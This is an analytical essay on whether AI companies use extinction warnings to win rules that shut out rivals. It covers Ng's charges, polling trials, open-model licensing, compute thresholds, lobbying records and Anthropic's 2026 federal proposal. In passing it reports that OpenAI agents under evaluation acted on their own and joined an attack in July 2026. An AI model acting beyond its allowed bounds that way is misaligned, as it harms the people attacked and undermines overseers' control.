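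One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in the third study, of 4,800 participants, and found a 0.11-point difference in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

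This is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least for the few minutes the experiment lasts. It is weaker evidence about legislators and newspapers. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a committee that spends a month on extinction can't spend that month on copyright. Whittaker and Barrett are mostly concerned with how institutions like these divide their attention, which the experiments didn't measure.

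### Scepticism without a claim about motive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the extinction framing without accusing anyone of bad faith. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations had to adapt to them. They expect the same of AI and think there will be time to build in controls. They oppose restricting access to models, partly because this would concentrate power in a few companies, and would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

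Their position is fairly close to Ng's policy conclusion, and it doesn't depend on what Altman or Amodei privately believe. Its weak point is the comparison with the slow spread of electricity, which is a good guide to systems that have no effect until people adopt them, but a less reliable one to AI agents that act on their own, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### Ng's statements in 2026

Ng widened his charge in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), a letter to readers in the 27 March issue of The Batch (2026). He describes an "anti-AI coalition" that keeps looking for arguments to slow AI down. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message turns people against AI, and to the lobbyists, politicians and companies "pursuing regulatory capture" that spread such messages. He compares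 them with oil companies, which he says spent years creating fear of nuclear power. He also supports a White House proposal to stop individual states from limiting AI development.

As evidence, Ng cites a large British study that he doesn't name, in which messages about extinction "largely failed" while those about warfare and the environment did better. He was probably referring to a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a British research group, describes in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. The group tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people to see which harms made them willing to act. Environmental damage came first and extinction last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives scores from the trial of 100 for the environment, 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala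 and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs, raise more concern.

The trial measured willingness to act, not belief, so people may have found extinction plausible but felt they could do nothing about it. The order of the arguments may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a case for safety rules that worked with both conservatives and liberals. The case covered jobs and children first, then the July attack, and only then future catastrophe.

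These results complicate Ng's older charge. If extinction is the weakest message with the public, it is a poor choice for a company that wants to frighten people into supporting regulation. The intended audience may instead be lawmakers. The same entrepreneur notes in the essay that ControlAI, a three-person campaign group, used the danger of extinction to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. That would be consistent with Ng's account, although the group that succeeded with the message was a non-profit, not a company.

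The idea of a single coalition is also doubtful. Campaigners who stress environmental damage often want to stop new data centres, which OpenAI and Anthropic need, so these companies can hardly be the bootleggers behind that campaign. Testing messages isn't a sign of bad faith either, since campaigners may sincerely worry about several harms and lead with the one people respond to.

In September Ng applied the charge to a new wave of warnings. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI companies cared too much about winning the race. Queally (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*, reports his warning that people in the industry feared "superhuman systems" might kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune, Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him and said the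 company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

Ng told Bloomberg TV the following week that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked fears earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was now doing so again. Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". That is historically wrong, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the case for extinction risk to a wide audience in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

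Coxon is also unlikely to have been promoting Anthropic. He accused it of gambling with people's lives, and a company advertising its products would hardly choose to have a senior researcher admit that it had no plan for controlling them. Constantin (2026) writes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that The Next Web's own reporting on the posts that followed found "imitation rather than coordination". Coxon's post had reached 150 million views, and within days technology workers were copying its format as a joke, with absurd endings in place of extinction. This is evidence against an organised campaign by the people who posted. Executives could still have taken advantage of an alarm they didn't start, and the best evidence on whether they did is which rules their companies have supported and opposed.

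## Whether large AI companies have sought rules that shut out rivals

Ng's charge assumes that the rules large companies asked for would keep open models and new companies out of the market. Whether licensing would do that depends mostly on how open models work and where lawmakers set the thresholds. Most of the large companies have lobbied for something quite different since 2023, which bears on whether they want such rules.

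### How licensing would affect open models

A developer can't take back an open model, because once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, run it on their own machines and train it further, often removing its safeguards. If a licence required developers to withdraw models that prove dangerous, a company that runs its model on its own servers could switch it off, but a company that had published the weights couldn't comply.

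Liability causes a similar problem. If developers are liable for harm done with modified copies of their models, they take on a risk they can't measure or control when they publish one. California's SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for a modified copy unless someone had spent more than $10 million on training it further. The fixed costs of compliance are also harder to bear for developers who give their models away, because they have no sales to recover the money from.

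A regulator could still license an open release. But it would have to consider everything others might later do to the model, so it would probably approve weak open models and refuse the strongest. People who think strong models are dangerous will see this as the purpose of the rule. Excluding open models therefore doesn't by itself show that a licensing scheme serves the industry. That depends on whether the danger is large enough to justify losing those models.

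### Regulating applications instead

In his Senate statement, Ng compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can drive a car and a 2-horsepower motor can drive a blender, but either could power machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors, and Ng thinks they should likewise leave AI models alone and regulate the products people build with them, according to how much harm each product could do and how many people it reaches. A chatbot with 100 million users would have much heavier duties than a research project with 100 users.

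He had made the same distinction in *Keep Open Source Free!*, where he praised the EU's draft AI Act for regulating uses such as sorting job applications. But he objected to its reporting requirements for companies that develop foundation models (general models that others build on), because those requirements also applied to organisations that planned to publish their code.

The motor analogy works well for harms that depend on context, such as bad medical advice, but less well when the model itself supplies the dangerous ability, since a motor doesn't provide instructions for making a weapon. Rules for applications also bind businesses that offer products, so they wouldn't bind a criminal who downloads an open model to attack a bank. Ng described a model still being tested in a company's data centre as "essentially a piece of math". The OpenAI agents that joined the attack of July 2026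 were being evaluated at the time, so a law limited to applications would probably not have covered them.

Elon Musk replied to Ng the day after the interview appeared. According to SiliconANGLE, he wrote that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Musk had founded an AI company that year, so he too had a stake in the matter. His reply suggests a rule that applies only above some threshold, and most later proposals have included one. SB 1047, for instance, applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train.

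No garage start-up comes near that, but large open models can cross a lower line. A common approximation for the computation used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released openly in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". Open models above that level lose the Act's exemption for open source.

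Thresholds therefore protect small developers better than they protect open models. Small companies can still suffer indirectly, because many build on open models that larger companies publish. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, cites two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that built on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

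### What researchers have found about industry influence

Soon after Ng's interview, in January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Most feared that industry influence would make regulation too weak or prevent it altogether. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that companies were trying to build regulatory barriers to entry. One said AI developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses. The other thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the 17 did not think industry had already captured US policy.

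Some interviewees also mentioned attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by raising its compute threshold and defining the open-source exemption broadly. Both changes would have helped open models, which is the reverse of what Ng alleged.

The sample was small, and nobody in it worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. One of the reasons for doubt also no longer holds, because Anthropic now has a market position worth defending. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was ahead in the AI race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

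Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, which range from lobbying and private meetings to disregard for existing law. They also found a narrative that justified the industry's position in 49 of the articles. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

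None of the 11 narratives concerns catastrophic risk. They include national interest, competitiveness, inconsistent rules and the idea that lawmakers don't understand technology. Some of the articles date from late 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety and extinction was often in the news, so annotators had a fair chance of encountering the topic.

However, the count reflects what journalists reported, and most private lobbying never reaches the news. The two people who coded each article also often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. They may also have recorded some extinction warnings as "hyping technologies" or "ethics washing", which are mechanisms in their scheme, not narratives. The missing narrative is only modest evidence against Ng, but it agrees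 with what most of the experts told Wei and colleagues.

Companies don't seem to get the rules they want through formal consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US regulations. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, and the paper found little sign that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. Companies that steer AI policy probably do so more in private meetings.

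### What the companies have lobbied for

| Date | Who | What they did | Does it support Ng? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, reported in June 2023 | OpenAI | Lobbied to soften the EU AI Act | No |
| May to September 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Asked for licensing in the United States | Yes |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Mostly no |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Proposed a ban on Chinese models | Partly |
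| August 2025 | Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president and others | Launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws | No |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Limited the use of Claude Fable 5 to build competing models | Partly |

OpenAI had already sought lighter rules in Europe when Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. TIME magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

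SB 1047 is a better test of Ng's theory than any speech, because it passed both houses of California's legislature. Meta's opposition is weak evidence, since Meta published open models and had good reason to fear the bill. OpenAI and Google, however, kept their best models closed. If they mainly wanted to burden open competitors, they should have welcomed a law that was harder on Meta than on them. But OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost, an objection Ng had also raised to compute thresholds.

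OpenAI's later statements make it hard to believe that the company still wanted a national licence and objected only to a Californian one, as a defender of Ng could argue. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A June 2026 blueprint, apparently OpenAI's, also leaves licensing out of its three main proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first proposal as writing recent and pending state safety laws into federal law and then overriding the states.

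Marc Andreessen wrote that AI executives who asked for regulation were "bootleggers", meaning that they stood to profit from it. Two years later, his firm joined the president of one of the accused companies, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, among the backers of Leading the Future, a group that began with more than $100 million.

OpenAI's proposal of March 2025 is the closest match to what Ng described. The company asked the US government to ban models produced in China, and its main example was DeepSeek, a rival that publishes its models' weights. But OpenAI based the request on security and privacy, not extinction, and in the same document it asked for relief from state AI laws.

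Ng attacked Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude Fable 5 when they appeared in June 2026. The limits suggest that Anthropic will hinder competitors where it can, but they can't be an example of regulatory capture, because a private company set them for its own product. The government restriction that followed, a US export licence requirement, applied to Anthropic itself.

### Amodei's plan

By late 2026 Anthropic was pushing harder for binding rules than any other large AI company, so Ng's charge now applies mainly to it. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company's support for regulation gets it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Doescher (2026) made that accusation in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, it can't afford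 to lose its place in what is effectively an oligopoly.

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law. The five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI
- government power over the pace of frontier development

The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

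Anthropic clearly has a motive, but it would have one whether or not the plan was a good idea. It is more useful to ask which companies the plan would cover, who would bear the cost and what would happen to open models.

Amodei wants the rules to apply to all frontier companies, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). His essay is only an outline. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June is more precise, and would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

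The financial test matters because the compute threshold is low. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 10²⁵ operations take roughly 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic on this point, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He would be right about a bill that relied on the compute threshold alone, but the financial test would exempt a start-up until it was no longer small in any ordinary sense. In 2023 Ng had asked for duties that grow with a company's reach, and on this point the June framework is closer to his position than to the licensing he attacked.

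Compliance would burden the smaller companies covered by the plan, the second-rank challengers, more than the leaders. A cost of $50 million a year, for example, would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic has also already adopted some of the measures voluntarily, including embedded evaluators, so a law would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that had done nothing. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described this strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law and makes its competitors meet them. Amodei says instead that Anthropic adopts good practices first so that others will follow.

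The speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest. It would stop Anthropic from using its strongest model immediately, and rivals could catch up during the delay. But if rivals had to wait just as long with each of their own new models, the companies' ranking might hardly change.

Ng's objection is strongest for open models. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, the government could in extreme cases require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which is impossible once the weights are public. Anthropic also proposes that developers protect their weights against theft, which makes little sense when anyone can download them. A large company that published a model above the thresholds, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, would struggle to comply, but the framework would not cover smaller developers of open models.

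It would also create channels for reporting "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Reporting these could improve safety, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But distillation is also a cheap way for a challenger to catch up, so of all the proposals, this one probably serves Anthropic's commercial interest most directly.

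Other parts of Anthropic's position don't fit a plan to close the market. The October draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. A company that mainly wanted to exclude rivals would have little reason to set the bar for blocking so high. It might do so to protect its own releases, but that would be regulatory capture through weak rules.

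Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that regulatory capture has occurred while lawmakers are still debating, and they question the sincerity of some accusers, including Andreessen and LeCun. In Amodei's case, there was not yet a law that could have been captured. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation had largely stalled in the United States, though this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January.

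### The antitrust suit and capture without intent

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement to compete less with one another. Ng makes a different accusation, that large companies use the law to exclude rivals. A voluntary slowdown by the four companies would probably help outsiders, who could keep working in the meantime. Public support for a policy is also much weaker evidence of collusion than a private deal would be.

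Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that industry can capture safety rules whatever their authors intend. One reason is that regulators have to learn much of what they know about advanced models from the companies that build them. In nine of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts said that companies use this advantage in knowledge to influence policy. Under the June framework, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, with input from industry and others. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals could press for lower thresholds at any of those reviews, even if Amodei's reasons for proposing the law were sincere.
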